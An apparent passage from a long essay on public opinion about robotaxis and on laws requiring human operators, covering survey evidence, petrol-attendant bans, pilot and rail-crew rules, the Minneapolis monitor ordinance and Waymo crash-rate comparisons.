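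In May 2026 the San Francisco Chronicle polled 1,077 registered voters using a different question. According to its article, which Mass Transit republished, 42% considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. The 42% isn't directly comparable with the 67% support in GrowSF's poll, where many of the people with mixed feelings would have had to pick a side. Among voters who took a side, 70% were favourable in both polls. Opinion therefore seems to have held up, even though a power cut in December 2025 left hundreds of Waymos stuck at intersections. This comparison is rough, because nobody knows how the 39% would have split.

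People who lived with robotaxis still disagreed about them, and politics evidently played a part. Among voters who called themselves progressives, 25% were favourable and 30% were against, compared with 54% and 10% of moderates, although both groups share the same streets. Jeffrey Tumlin, the city's former transport chief, told the Chronicle that progressives are naturally more suspicious of technology that threatens jobs. Seeing robotaxis drive well for more years would not address that concern about jobs.

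### Cities with and without robotaxis

Americans who live where Waymo operates support robotaxis more than other Americans do. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* describes a survey of more than 3,000 people by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market research project. In Waymo's service areas, 52% thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Most parents in both groups would not let their children ride in a robotaxi, but 30% of those in Waymo's areas would, compared with 12% of other parents.

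Opinion in cities without a robotaxi service is much like opinion in the rest of the country. In a January 2026 EVIR survey of 500 New Yorkers, 34% wanted robotaxis to be legal and 45% wanted them to be illegal, according to City & State's *Poll* (2026). Waymo began testing in Toronto in October 2026. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a month later, 36% of residents supported paid rides with no driver and 51% opposed them.

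However, companies tend to start in cities where the law allows robotaxis and many people already use ride-hailing apps, so residents may have been more favourable from the start. A better test would be to survey several cities, including some that never get a service, before any launch and again a year or two later. Toronto's poll could serve as one baseline, since Waymo does not plan to carry passengers there until 2028.

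A June 2026 poll by the group Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States has the same weakness. FOX 4's *Poll* reports that 36% of people in Austin considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Waymo opened in Austin about a year before it opened in the other two cities, which is consistent with exposure making people see the vehicles as safer. But Austin also has a large technology industry, and its residents may like new technology more.

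Los Angeles is a counterexample, or at least a slower case. Waymo has been open to everyone there since November 2024, according to LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA*. In a spring 2026 survey of 1,280 county residents, 5% had used a driverless taxi in the past year and 28% had used a ride-hailing service with a driver. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) reports that only 9% rated autonomous vehicles safe from accidents, the lowest share for any form of transport. Ratings for other cars were also low, at 27% for private cars and 12% for Uber and Lyft. Waymo serves only part of the county, so many respondents may rarely see its cars.

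The same residents were less worried about crime in a driverless taxi than in one with a driver. About 21% of women rated autonomous vehicles safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for Uber and Lyft, while the figures for men were 25% and 23%. Some passengers in New York's elevators had wanted an operator to protect them from strangers, but a taxi driver is usually a stranger too, and some women feel safer without one.

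Familiarity with one driverless machine may not make people comfortable with another. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most Londoners would be uncomfortable in a self-driving car, while its *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* reports that most would be comfortable on a self-driving train, especially with a member of staff on board. The Docklands Light Railway already runs self-driving trains with staff on board, so familiarity could explain the difference, but the fact that trains have their own tracks could explain it just as well.

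### Riders and non-riders

Three American surveys compare people who have ridden in a driverless car with people who haven't. In the Pew Research Center's survey of February 2026, Bishop found that 40% of riders would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* presents results from the Transportation Heartbeat of America survey, which reached 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. For *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024), J.D. Power surveyed 773 people in five cities with robotaxis and 3,000 people nationally.

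| Survey | Measure | Riders | Non-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop, 2026 | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala, 2026 | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
| J.D. Power, 2024 | Confident about riding | 76% | 34% in robotaxi cities, 20% nationally |

These gaps are very large for opinion research, but self-selection could produce them. People who already like the idea of a driverless car are more likely to try one, so riders would be more comfortable than non-riders even if riding changed nobody's mind.

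Self-selection alone could produce Pew's results if very comfortable people were about nine times as likely as others to have taken a ride. Very comfortable riders make up about 2% of all adults (40% of the 5% who have ridden), and equally comfortable non-riders make up nearly 5%. A ninefold difference is large but not absurd. Batur and Pendyala found that adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those aged 65 and over, and that people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college education.

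J.D. Power took a more direct approach in its 2023 study and asked riders whether their trust had changed. ITS Digest reports that 47% gained trust during a ride, while 51% already had high trust and kept it. If the 47% remembered correctly, riding changed many minds, but people often misremember what they used to think. The riders were also early adopters, and more nervous passengers might react differently.

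The 34% figure for people who live near robotaxis but have not ridden in one is less open to this objection, because people see the cars whether or not they like them. The 14-point gap between this group and the national sample is much smaller than the gap between riders and non-riders. It could still reflect other differences between people in big cities and the rest of the country, but it is probably a better guide to how living near the cars affects people's views.

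### The same people before and after a ride

Questioning people before and after a ride removes much of the self-selection problem, because each person's later answers are compared with their own earlier ones. Mason, Carney and Gaspar (2022), in *Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America*, did this with 85 people over 65 in Iowa. Earlier trials with older people had mostly used shuttles that ran at under 10 miles an hour for about 15 minutes. The Iowa ride took 90 minutes, reached highway speeds, and crossed gravel roads and small towns.

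After the ride, passengers trusted automated vehicles more, thought them more reliable and were less suspicious of them. Their intention to use one also rose, but not significantly once the researchers corrected for the number of questions tested. The effects were small. Judging by the published test statistics, whether someone answered before or after the ride accounts for about 3% of the variation in trust and 5% of the variation in suspicion.

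The passengers were volunteers, and Mason and colleagues acknowledge that reluctant people probably stayed away. A safety driver sat at the controls throughout, with a co-pilot alongside and a researcher in the back, so the study is a poor test of whether people would accept a ride without a human operator. Passengers filled in the second survey on board, so the study cannot show whether their increased trust lasted beyond the ride. There was no comparison group, and some passengers may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

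The shuttle drove itself for 58% of the route in the project's first phase and more than 90% in the third. Passengers in later phases felt safer, but this may not be because the shuttle drove better. Each phase had different passengers, and the later groups may have been more confident before they boarded. The ride did not change opinions significantly more in one phase than in another.

A bad ride can have the opposite effect. *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians* (2023) surveyed 161 people before and after a test ride in an autonomous shuttle and found that abrupt braking made attitudes worse, especially when people imagined driving a car near the shuttle. People with high incomes or long commutes were more cautious at first but became significantly more positive if the ride went well. These results fit the experiments on algorithm aversion.

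Researchers have tended to recruit volunteers for such trials. For *Predicting Autonomous Shuttle Acceptance in Older Drivers*, they recruited 104 drivers aged 65 or over through flyers, Facebook groups and community contacts, and paid each of them $25. A city could run a stronger test by inviting a random sample of residents, giving half of them ten free robotaxi rides by lottery, and surveying everyone again after six months. The analysis would have to include people who declined the rides, or self-selection would again bias the results. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey of pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, still listed tracking attitudes over time as future work.

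### Choosing between a driver and a robotaxi

A Toronto poll asked people to choose between a car with a driver and a Waymo. When both cost $20 and arrived at the same time, 71% chose the driver and 15% chose the Waymo. When the Waymo cost $5 less, nearly 60% still chose the driver and 27% chose the Waymo, so most people said they would pay a third more for a human driver. Hardly any of them had used a robotaxi and the choices were hypothetical, so the poll measures acceptability and is not evidence of what they will do in 2028.

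Riders' preferences depend on the trip. When J.D. Power asked riders to assume equal fares, 77% preferred a robotaxi for a private conversation, but in an area they didn't know well, riders preferred a ride-hailing service with a driver. Some evidently value a driver's local knowledge or help, which a good safety record does not replace.

Low fares can attract people to robotaxis whatever they think of human drivers. In Wuhan, in central China, the technology company Baidu charged roughly a third of the normal taxi fare. *From Trial to Deployment* (Cai and Wang, 2026) analysed 336 responses from travellers, about 60% of whom had used the service. Respondents ranked a robotaxi, an ordinary taxi, public transport and a private car for ten realistic trips. The two strongest predictors of choosing the robotaxi were sensitivity to cost and a general intention to use it.

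Cai and Wang surveyed people in Wuhan only once, so their results show less about how opinion there has changed. Their sample also over-represents robotaxi users, because they collected many of the responses at pick-up points. Only about 20% of the ride-hailing drivers they approached took part, compared with about 50% of other people, because the drivers saw the service as competition.

### When the safety monitor leaves

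Robotaxi companies usually begin with a monitor in the car, an employee who can take over if something goes wrong. Tesla started its Austin service this way in 2025 and announced in January 2026 that some cars would run without one. In an EVIR survey of 2,081 Americans that March, 84% were uncomfortable with the decision and 81% thought Tesla should not be allowed to offer rides without a monitor on board (Hawkins, 2026, *Most people still don't want anything to do with robotaxis*).

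Those figures may partly reflect distrust of Tesla. The same survey presented Tesla's crash record alongside Waymo's, and 87% said they were concerned about the safety of Tesla's robotaxis. If people saw the crash data before the question about monitors, it probably raised the share who objected. But in 2023, 79% of Americans told YouGov that driverless cars in general should have a human backup driver. The questions were worded differently, but the demand was at least as widespread in the later survey, two and a half years on.

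The Toronto poll found a similar preference for a person in the car, with 64% supporting tests of Waymos with a human driver and 36% supporting paid rides without one. Part of the 28-point difference may come from the change from testing to a paid service. Asked what should happen next, 35% wanted more testing with a driver and no public driverless rides, while 30% wanted to try driverless rides in selected areas.

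Two thirds of San Francisco voters, by contrast, supported passenger service in "fully autonomous, driverless vehicles". They had seen driverless cars on their streets for several years, mostly Waymo's rather than Tesla's. A survey that asked San Franciscans EVIR's question, once about Tesla and once about Waymo, would show how much familiarity and the company involved each affect support.

Tesla removed its monitors more slowly than the announcement suggested. *The vast majority of Tesla Robotaxi rides in Austin* (Molla) reports that observers at first counted about two cars without monitors in a fleet of roughly 45. *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* (Electrek) describes video of other Teslas, with monitors inside, following those cars. By September, according to Fortune (2026), Tesla had more than 200 cars without monitors in six cities, and Waymo had more than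 4,000 in 14 cities.

Public discomfort did not stop that expansion, but the number of cars doesn't measure how passengers reacted. Tesla could have measured this fairly easily, because for several months some of its Austin passengers got a car with a human monitor and others got one without, at the same fare. If it had told passengers which kind was coming, the difference in cancellation rates would show how many people cared enough to wait for another car.

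Shuttle passengers sometimes want an operator even when they seem relaxed. *A Wizard-of-Oz Shuttle as an Experimental Platform* describes a trial in which Prencipe and colleagues recorded passengers' brain activity with a headset. They found no sign of raised stress, yet passengers said in interviews that they preferred having an operator on board. There was an operator on board during the trial, which may partly explain why passengers were calm.

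Riding in an autonomous vehicle may also make people less likely to want a driver, even if they still want some control. Three in four people in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted to be able to take manual control of an autonomous vehicle if something went wrong, and those who had ridden in one were just as likely to want this as those who had not. In J.D. Power's 2024 study, one of the features people most wanted in a robotaxi was a button that connects passengers to local emergency services.

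## Laws and rules that keep a human operator in place

Riders' wishes often don't decide whether a machine keeps its operator, because a law, licence condition, labour agreement or company rule can require a human operator or attendant to be present. Some of these operator requirements have lasted for more than 70 years, while others ended soon after the machine could run without the person. The ones that ended matter just as much, because a trait that the lasting requirements share might seem to explain why they lasted even if the others had it too.

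### Petrol attendants in New Jersey and Oregon

New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949 and is the last US state with a general ban. The main reason given in the law is fire risk, since an attendant can make sure drivers switch off their engines and don't smoke. The legislature also argued that where self-service is legal, the higher price of full service pushes poorer people into pumping their own.

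According to a popular account, a station owner in Hackensack let drivers fill their own tanks in the late 1940s and undercut his rivals by a few cents a gallon, so the rivals lobbied for a ban on self-service. If that is right, the rule began as protection for competitors, though it was justified on safety grounds.

Public opinion has since become the main reason New Jersey still bans self-service petrol. Governor Jon Corzine proposed a trial of self-service in 2006 but dropped it after complaints. Bills to allow self-service failed in 2015 and 2022. By 2022 the station owners' association wanted self-service because its members could not find enough attendants. But a Rutgers-Eagleton poll that year found that 73% of residents preferred to have someone pump their petrol and 22% to do it themselves.

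Many New Jersey drivers have used self-service, which is legal in every neighbouring state, so lack of exposure can't explain that result. They may like staying in a warm car. They also see no separate charge for the attendant, and for many years low petrol taxes made full service in New Jersey cheaper than self-service across the border.

Oregon banned self-service gas in 1951. Its legislature eventually listed 17 reasons for the ban, including fire risk, crime, slippery ground and job losses. In 1982, about 58% of voters chose to keep it. The state later made exceptions, allowing rural stations to offer self-service at night from 2016 and, in many counties, at all hours from 2018. It also temporarily suspended the ban during the pandemic.

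In August 2023 Oregon ended the general ban. Stations in the more populous counties may now offer self-service at up to half of their pumps, but they must staff the others and charge the same price at both. The earlier exceptions may have shown drivers that self-service was harmless. They also gave station owners, who were short of staff, a working example to show legislators. Oregon and New Jersey had nearly the same rule for 70 years, but only Oregon, where lawmakers had loosened it in small steps, ended it.

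### Two pilots in the cockpit

Airliners once carried a flight engineer, who monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems. As those systems became automatic, American manufacturers designed jets for two pilots, and the pilots' union fought to keep a third person. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new jets safely. Flight engineers disappeared over the following decades as airlines replaced older aircraft with them. Passengers had little say in the change, and few would have noticed it, because the engineer sat behind the cockpit door.

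The requirement for two pilots remains in force. The American rule in its current form dates from the mid-1960s, and European rules are similar for large airliners. Regulators justify the requirement by the workload, the need for one pilot to check the other, and the risk that one falls ill. Pilots' unions are its most active defenders. In 2018 they helped defeat a proposal in Congress to fund research on single-pilot cargo planes.

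Europe's aviation safety regulator, EASA, has examined a smaller change, in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Its June 2025 study concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The lone pilot might fall asleep or become incapacitated, the resting pilot might be groggy on waking, and neither would be checking the other. Better cockpit technology could change the study's conclusion.

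Regulators can respond to a danger posed by a human operator by asking for more people. In March 2015 a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board. Within days, EASA recommended that two people be in the cockpit at all times, but it relaxed this recommendation the following year.

Passengers seem to agree with the pilots, at least about flights with no pilot at all. In a 2017 survey of about 8,000 people by the bank UBS, 54% said they were unlikely to take such a flight and only 17% said they were likely to. No airline offers these flights, so the answers measure acceptability, and they don't show what people think of flights with a single pilot.

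Passengers would save little if airlines flew with one pilot instead of two. If the second pilot costs an airline $300 an hour and the plane carries 150 people, each passenger pays $2 an hour for that pilot. An airline with hundreds of planes would save a great deal, but a passenger comparing fares might not notice the difference.

### Freight crews, guards and ticket offices

American railways have fought over crew size for most of a century. Diesel locomotives didn't need the firemen who had tended the boilers on steam locomotives, but a strong union secured a 1937 labour agreement that kept firemen on most diesels for a generation. The railways called this featherbedding, meaning paying people for unnecessary work. In 1963 Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration, and the arbitrators let the railways phase out about 90% of firemen's jobs on freight trains and in yards.

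Freight train crews later settled at two people, an engineer who drives and a conductor. The case for requiring two-person crews by federal law grew after July 2013, when an oil train that a lone engineer had parked for the night rolled into the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the disaster.

In 2016, the Federal Railroad Administration proposed a rule requiring two-person train crews, though it admitted that it had no conclusive data on whether one-person crews were less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 under a new president, and a court threw out the withdrawal in 2021. The agency adopted a rule in April 2024, with exceptions that include some small railways, and railways challenged it in court. More than 13,000 people and organisations had commented on the final version, nearly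 all in favour. These comments don't measure public opinion, because the unions had urged their members to write and most people never meet a freight conductor.

In Britain the dispute is about guards, who work on passenger trains, where they help passengers and usually control the doors. They are closer to attendants than to operators. Some trains have run without guards since the early 1980s, with the driver closing the doors. When Southern, which runs trains south of London, extended this practice in 2016, the RMT union began strikes that lasted well into 2017. The rail regulator said trains could run safely this way with suitable equipment and procedures.

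Southern made most of the changes it wanted, though it kept a second member of staff on most of the trains involved. Merseyrail, around Liverpool, agreed to keep its guards after a long dispute. In December 2022 train companies made a national pay offer that depended on more driver-only trains. The RMT rejected it, and the companies dropped the condition. Results have varied between companies, and differences in what passengers want do not easily explain why.

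Ticket offices are a different case because their staff sell tickets and help people instead of controlling a machine. In July 2023, train companies in England proposed closing nearly all of their roughly 1,000 offices, arguing that only about 12% of tickets were still sold there. Unions and disability groups objected. Two passenger watchdogs received about 750,000 responses to a consultation and opposed every closure. On 31 October, the government told the companies to withdraw the plan.

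Most passengers had evidently stopped using ticket offices, but many people wanted them to stay. Some need help with a machine or a wheelchair ramp, and others may want an office there in case something goes wrong. The procedure also mattered, because rail companies could not close an office without a public consultation, which gave scattered objectors a deadline and somewhere to send their objections. London Underground, which followed a different process, had closed its ticket offices by the end of 2015 despite strikes.

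### Minneapolis

Minneapolis came close to requiring a person in every robotaxi. Waymo began testing there in November 2025 with people behind the wheel. Within weeks, several city council members wanted to stop it, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Some Minneapolis City Council members want to stop Waymo driverless cars* (2025). Jamal Osman, whose ward includes many East African immigrants who drive for Uber and Lyft, warned that thousands would lose their work. Aisha Chughtai, the council's vice president, said the city should not allow experiments with driverless cars on its residents.

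The drivers were already organised. According to the City of Minneapolis' *Ward 2 updates*, hundreds of them went to City Hall in autumn 2022 to complain about pay. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed a minimum rate for drivers in 2023 and another version in 2024, when the council overrode his veto by 10 votes to 3.

State law left room for the city to at least try to act. In March 2026, Minnesota legislators debated a bill that would let the state's transport commissioner approve driverless services. Route Fifty's *Labor advocates try to put the brakes on unregulated, self-driving Waymo cars* (2026) reports that Waymo had hired four lobbyists at the Capitol. Another bill, in the Minnesota House, defined a "human safety operator" as a licensed person in the driver's seat and would set up a board to study the effects on workers and small businesses.

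The Minnesota legislature passed no rules for driverless cars, and people then disagreed about whether existing law allowed them. Brad Tabke, who co-chairs the House transport committee, said it did not, according to CBS News' *Waymo's future in Twin Cities uncertain* (2026). MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026) calls the matter a legal grey area, because the rules of the road assume a driver who can take responsibility after a crash.

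In September 2026 Osman, Robin Wonsley, Jason Chavez and Aurin Chowdhury proposed a Minneapolis ordinance requiring a "human monitor" in the driver's seat of any commercial autonomous vehicle. The monitor would need a driving licence and earn at least the minimum wage, and the company would need a city licence. The monitor would also have immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). The rule would take effect in October 2027.

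The sponsors cited both safety and jobs. On safety, Wonsley told MPR News that the ordinance "gives us that very basic protection" while the city worked on fuller rules. The four sponsors warned in a joint statement that drivers and their families "could begin to lose income to big tech companies" (quoted in Timar-Wilcox, 2026, *Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated cars*). Osman pointed to the drivers' local ties, saying, "The drivers live here, they work here, they spend their money".

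Their argument about jobs was more specific than their argument about safety. Requiring a monitor creates one job per car, but the effect on safety depends on whether the monitor stays attentive. When a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver at the wheel was looking at a phone. Someone paid the minimum wage to watch a car drive itself for eight hours could easily end up supervising it in name only.

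A council committee approved the ordinance by 7 votes to 4, with two members absent, and the full council passed it on 1 October. Frey said the next day that it ["doesn't make sense"](Longworth).

Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the city's robotaxi ordinance and explained his decision in a television interview (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). Before the veto, his spokesperson called the ordinance "a back door ban, and a bait for the state" to overrule the city (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday*). Frey wanted the state to write the rules instead.

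On 15 October the council tried to override the veto but got only seven of the nine votes it needed, with five against, so Minneapolis has no operator requirement of its own. Waymo has not started carrying passengers there. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reports that Wonsley promised after the vote to keep fighting what she called the "economic and physical dangers of autonomous robotaxis". In the same week neighbouring St. Paul ordered a study of possible rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protection.

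Waymo also called the ordinance a de facto ban, and the claim has some merit, because the company would have to pay for a monitor as well as the equipment that replaces a driver. At a minimum wage of about $16 an hour, a monitor in a car that completes two rides an hour adds roughly $8 to the cost of each ride.

### Boston, New York and California

Boston councillors Henry Santana and Erin Murphy proposed a measure similar to Minneapolis's in July 2025, and it went to committee on 6 August, according to the City of Boston's *City Council Committee On Government Operations Hearing On Docket #1432*. Rogelberg's article in Fortune is therefore wrong that no other American city had proposed one. It may be right that no other city had passed one, which would make Minneapolis's council the first to do so.

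Boston's proposal went further than Minneapolis's. It would have barred commercial autonomous vehicles until a committee had studied their effects on traffic and jobs, and any later permit would have required a human safety operator on board. Reason's *Union-Backed Boston Ordinance Would Require Drivers in Driverless Waymos* (2025) notes that four labour organisations would have had seats on the committee. Claims Journal (2025) quotes a Waymo spokesperson calling the plan a ban "based entirely on vibes" and reports that the sponsors came from both the progressive and moderate wings of the council.

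The unions argued that robotaxis threatened safety as well as jobs. In a press release, the Teamsters (2025), who represent many American drivers, quoted a paramedic who feared that a robotaxi would block an ambulance. By July 2026 Boston was still trying to pass rules. The campaign has continued nearby. *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) describes groups warning a committee in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that October about the risks to both safety and jobs.

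In New York, drivers and their allies only had to block a change to keep the existing rules. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies pilot services without human operators outside New York City (Bloomberg, *New York's Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion*, 2026). Taxi and ride-hailing drivers, unions and transit workers opposed the proposal, according to Fortune (2026). Hochul withdrew it on 19 February, and a spokesperson told Reuters that "the support was not there" (*New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal*, 2026).

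New York City's trial of eight Waymos with specialists behind the wheel ended on 31 March. Zipper (2026) wrote in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype* that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, did not seem eager to revive it. New York keeps its drivers without a new requirement because its traffic law already assumes a person with a hand on the wheel.

California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human safety operator in heavy autonomous vehicles, such as trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The later bill covered vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024). Smart Cities Dive reported that Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, who wrote the bills, pointed to driverless cars in San Francisco that had blocked emergency vehicles and driven into downed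 wires.

Aguiar-Curry tried again in 2025 with a bill on commercial delivery vehicles. The Assembly passed it 57 to 7 (Office of Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, 2025). An analysis for the California Legislature quotes the argument that up to 3 million transport jobs were at risk and that a human must be able to step in during emergencies. LegiScan's *CA AB33* shows the bill went to the Senate's inactive file that September.

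California's Department of Motor Vehicles did not allow heavy driverless trucks until 2026. On 28 April, it adopted rules that permit them (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The Teamsters called the decision "reckless" and promised to sue, according to Safety+Health's *New California DMV regs permit large driverless trucks*. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) reports that leading politicians have promised to overturn the rules.

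These fights look more alike when sorted by who wanted to change the law.

| Proposal | Intended change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis ordinance, 2026 | Require a person | Mayor's veto |
| Boston ordinance, 2025 | Require a person | Not passed by July 2026 |
| California truck bills, 2023 and 2024 | Require a person | Governor's vetoes |
| California delivery bill, 2025 | Require a person | Stalled in the Senate |
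| Minnesota state bill, 2026 | Allow driverless services | Failed |
| New York proposal, 2026 | Allow driverless pilots | Withdrawn |
| Oregon state bill, 2026 | Allow driverless services | Failed |
| California truck rules, 2026 | Allow driverless trucks | Adopted |

Only the last of these changed the law, and an agency adopted it without a vote in the legislature. The side that needed new legislation usually lost. But the list leaves out states that welcomed driverless cars early. OPB's *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (2026) reports that more than 16 states have laws that override city rules, so city councils there could not require a person in every car.

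Texas responded to robotaxis that blocked emergency crews by requiring licences and emergency plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A bill before the California Senate Judiciary Committee would require remote supervisors to be in the United States and hold a California driving licence, and would regulate how many cars each could handle. Remote supervision would keep a person involved at a much lower cost per ride than a monitor in each car.

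### What lasting rules have in common

Four traits might help a requirement for a human operator last: an organised workforce, a cost that users hardly notice, the risk of a rare but catastrophic failure, and a rule that is hard to reopen. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Requirement | Organised workforce | Cost users notice | Catastrophe possible | Hard to reopen | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
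| New Jersey petrol attendants | Weak | Low | Fire, but rare elsewhere | Yes | In force since 1949 |
| Oregon petrol attendants | Weak | Low | Fire, but rare elsewhere | Less so after exceptions | General ban ended in 2023 |
| Two airline pilots | Strong | Low | Yes | Yes | In force |
| Flight engineers | Strong | Low | Yes | No, new aircraft reopened it | Gone from new jets since the 1980s |
| Firemen on diesel locomotives | Strong | None | Weak case | No, arbitrators could end it | Mostly ended after 1963 |
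| Two-person freight crews | Strong | None | Yes | Partly | Federal rule since 2024 |
| British train guards | Strong | Low, apart from strikes | Weak case | Varies by company | Mixed |
| English ticket offices | Strong | Low | No | Yes, needs consultation | Kept in 2023 |
| Minneapolis robotaxi monitors | Strong | High | A crash, but few people per car | Never in force | Vetoed |

A strong union is not enough to keep a human operator in place, since flight engineers and locomotive firemen had strong unions and still lost their jobs. Nor is one always necessary, as New Jersey's petrol attendants have kept their jobs without much of a union. Unions do seem able to slow a change and win good terms for the workers affected, as RATP's drivers did in Paris.

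Nearly every rule in the table costs users little, so low cost can't explain why some rules lasted and others ended, though it may still be necessary for a rule to last. The Minneapolis monitor is the only case in which a user would pay most of one worker's wage. Robotaxi passengers can compare fares with those of direct competitors, whereas New Jersey drivers have no cheaper self-service pump at the same station for comparison.

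The risk of catastrophe seems to matter most when people are writing or defending a rule. The Lac-Mégantic rail disaster made crew size a policy issue, although nobody could show that a second person would have helped. The same fear did not keep flight engineers in the cockpit. Automation took over most of their work, whereas nobody has yet shown that it can replace a second pilot when the first one collapses.

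The remaining trait, how hard the rule is to reopen, fits the outcomes best. The requirements that ended had come up for decision again because of, for example, a new aircraft, an arbitration board or a series of exceptions. The fit is partly hindsight, though, since any rule that has ended will look as if it was easy to reopen. Nine cases are also too few to separate the effects of four traits. A fairer test would be to rate many requirements on these traits as of the date they began, without knowing which ones survived, and then see which ratings predicted survival.

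### Lobbying or public demand

Critics argue that operator requirements reflect lobbying by workers more than public demand. Reason magazine calls the Teamsters' bills protectionist and doubts that riders, who would gain from cheaper and safer taxis, have any reason to support them. Much of the record fits this view. Competitors seem to have pushed for New Jersey's ban, Boston's proposed committee would have included unions, and the sponsors in Minneapolis spoke about drivers' incomes at least as much as about crashes.

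Both sides lobby, however. SiliconANGLE's *New York reverses plans to allow robotaxis in major blow to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo has spent about $1.8 million on lobbying in New York since 2019, but the state still reversed its plans. MASSterList describes Massachusetts legislators as caught between a rich industry and powerful unions. Commercial interests can also side with drivers. Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says 'Way-No' to Driverless Cabs* (2026) reports that a drivers' group linked to Uber cheered Hochul's decision.

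The public also supports many of these rules. Most Americans told YouGov that they wanted backup drivers in driverless cars. Oregon's voters chose by secret ballot to keep their petrol attendants, though lobbies could advertise to them. New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol remained after the station owners' association stopped supporting it.

Many American survey respondents and French train passengers also worried about the loss of jobs, so a politician who defends drivers' incomes may be representing them as well as the union.

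Lobbying probably does more than public demand to determine which rules reach a vote, because drivers have much more at stake than riders. That would explain why there are campaigns on behalf of taxi and truck drivers but hardly any on behalf of riders who want an operator in an ordinary elevator. Public demand then affects how hard a proposed rule is to defeat.

Polls overstate public demand for human operators if people would not pay for them. Oregon could help measure that demand because many of its gas stations now have staffed and self-service pumps side by side at the same price. Counting which pumps drivers choose when there is no queue would show how many still want an attendant. Letting some stations charge a few cents more at the staffed pumps would show how much the service is worth to those drivers.

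## Safety record or convenience: evidence on what changed minds

Counting the drivers who choose attended petrol pumps would show how many want an attendant, but not why. The same problem arises with robotaxis and driverless trains. The timing of a fall in demand can help identify its cause, because each explanation predicts a change at a different moment.

If safety changes minds, demand for a driver should fall as a good record builds up, especially among people who know the record, and rise after a crash. If convenience matters more, demand should follow fares, waiting times and journey times, even when the crash rate stays the same. If habit matters most, demand should start to fall in each place when the machines arrive there. If owners remove operators to save money, operators should disappear once equipment costs less than wages, and public opinion may change later or not at all.

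These predictions overlap in practice. A growing robotaxi service becomes more familiar, more convenient and better documented all at once.

### Robotaxi crash rates

The main independent comparison of robotaxis with human drivers is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal government, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. Only 22% of the crashes met that standard, including 64 involving Waymo cars with no driver.

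Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver between 2021 and 2024 and had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, with motorways excluded for both. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Waymo estimates that average drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over that distance, while its cars had about 180.

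| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Reduction in crashes with any injury | 81% | 82% |
| Reduction in crashes with serious injury or death | Not given | 95% |
| San Francisco: Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| San Francisco: human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 1.27 | 6.71 |

The overall reductions in injury crashes are almost identical, but the San Francisco results depend heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers there is five times the institute's. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most and adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes. The institute makes no such allowance, and its figure covers the wider urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's higher figure for its own cars is still only about half the institute's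 rate for human drivers.

The results also vary by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though very few crashes had happened there.

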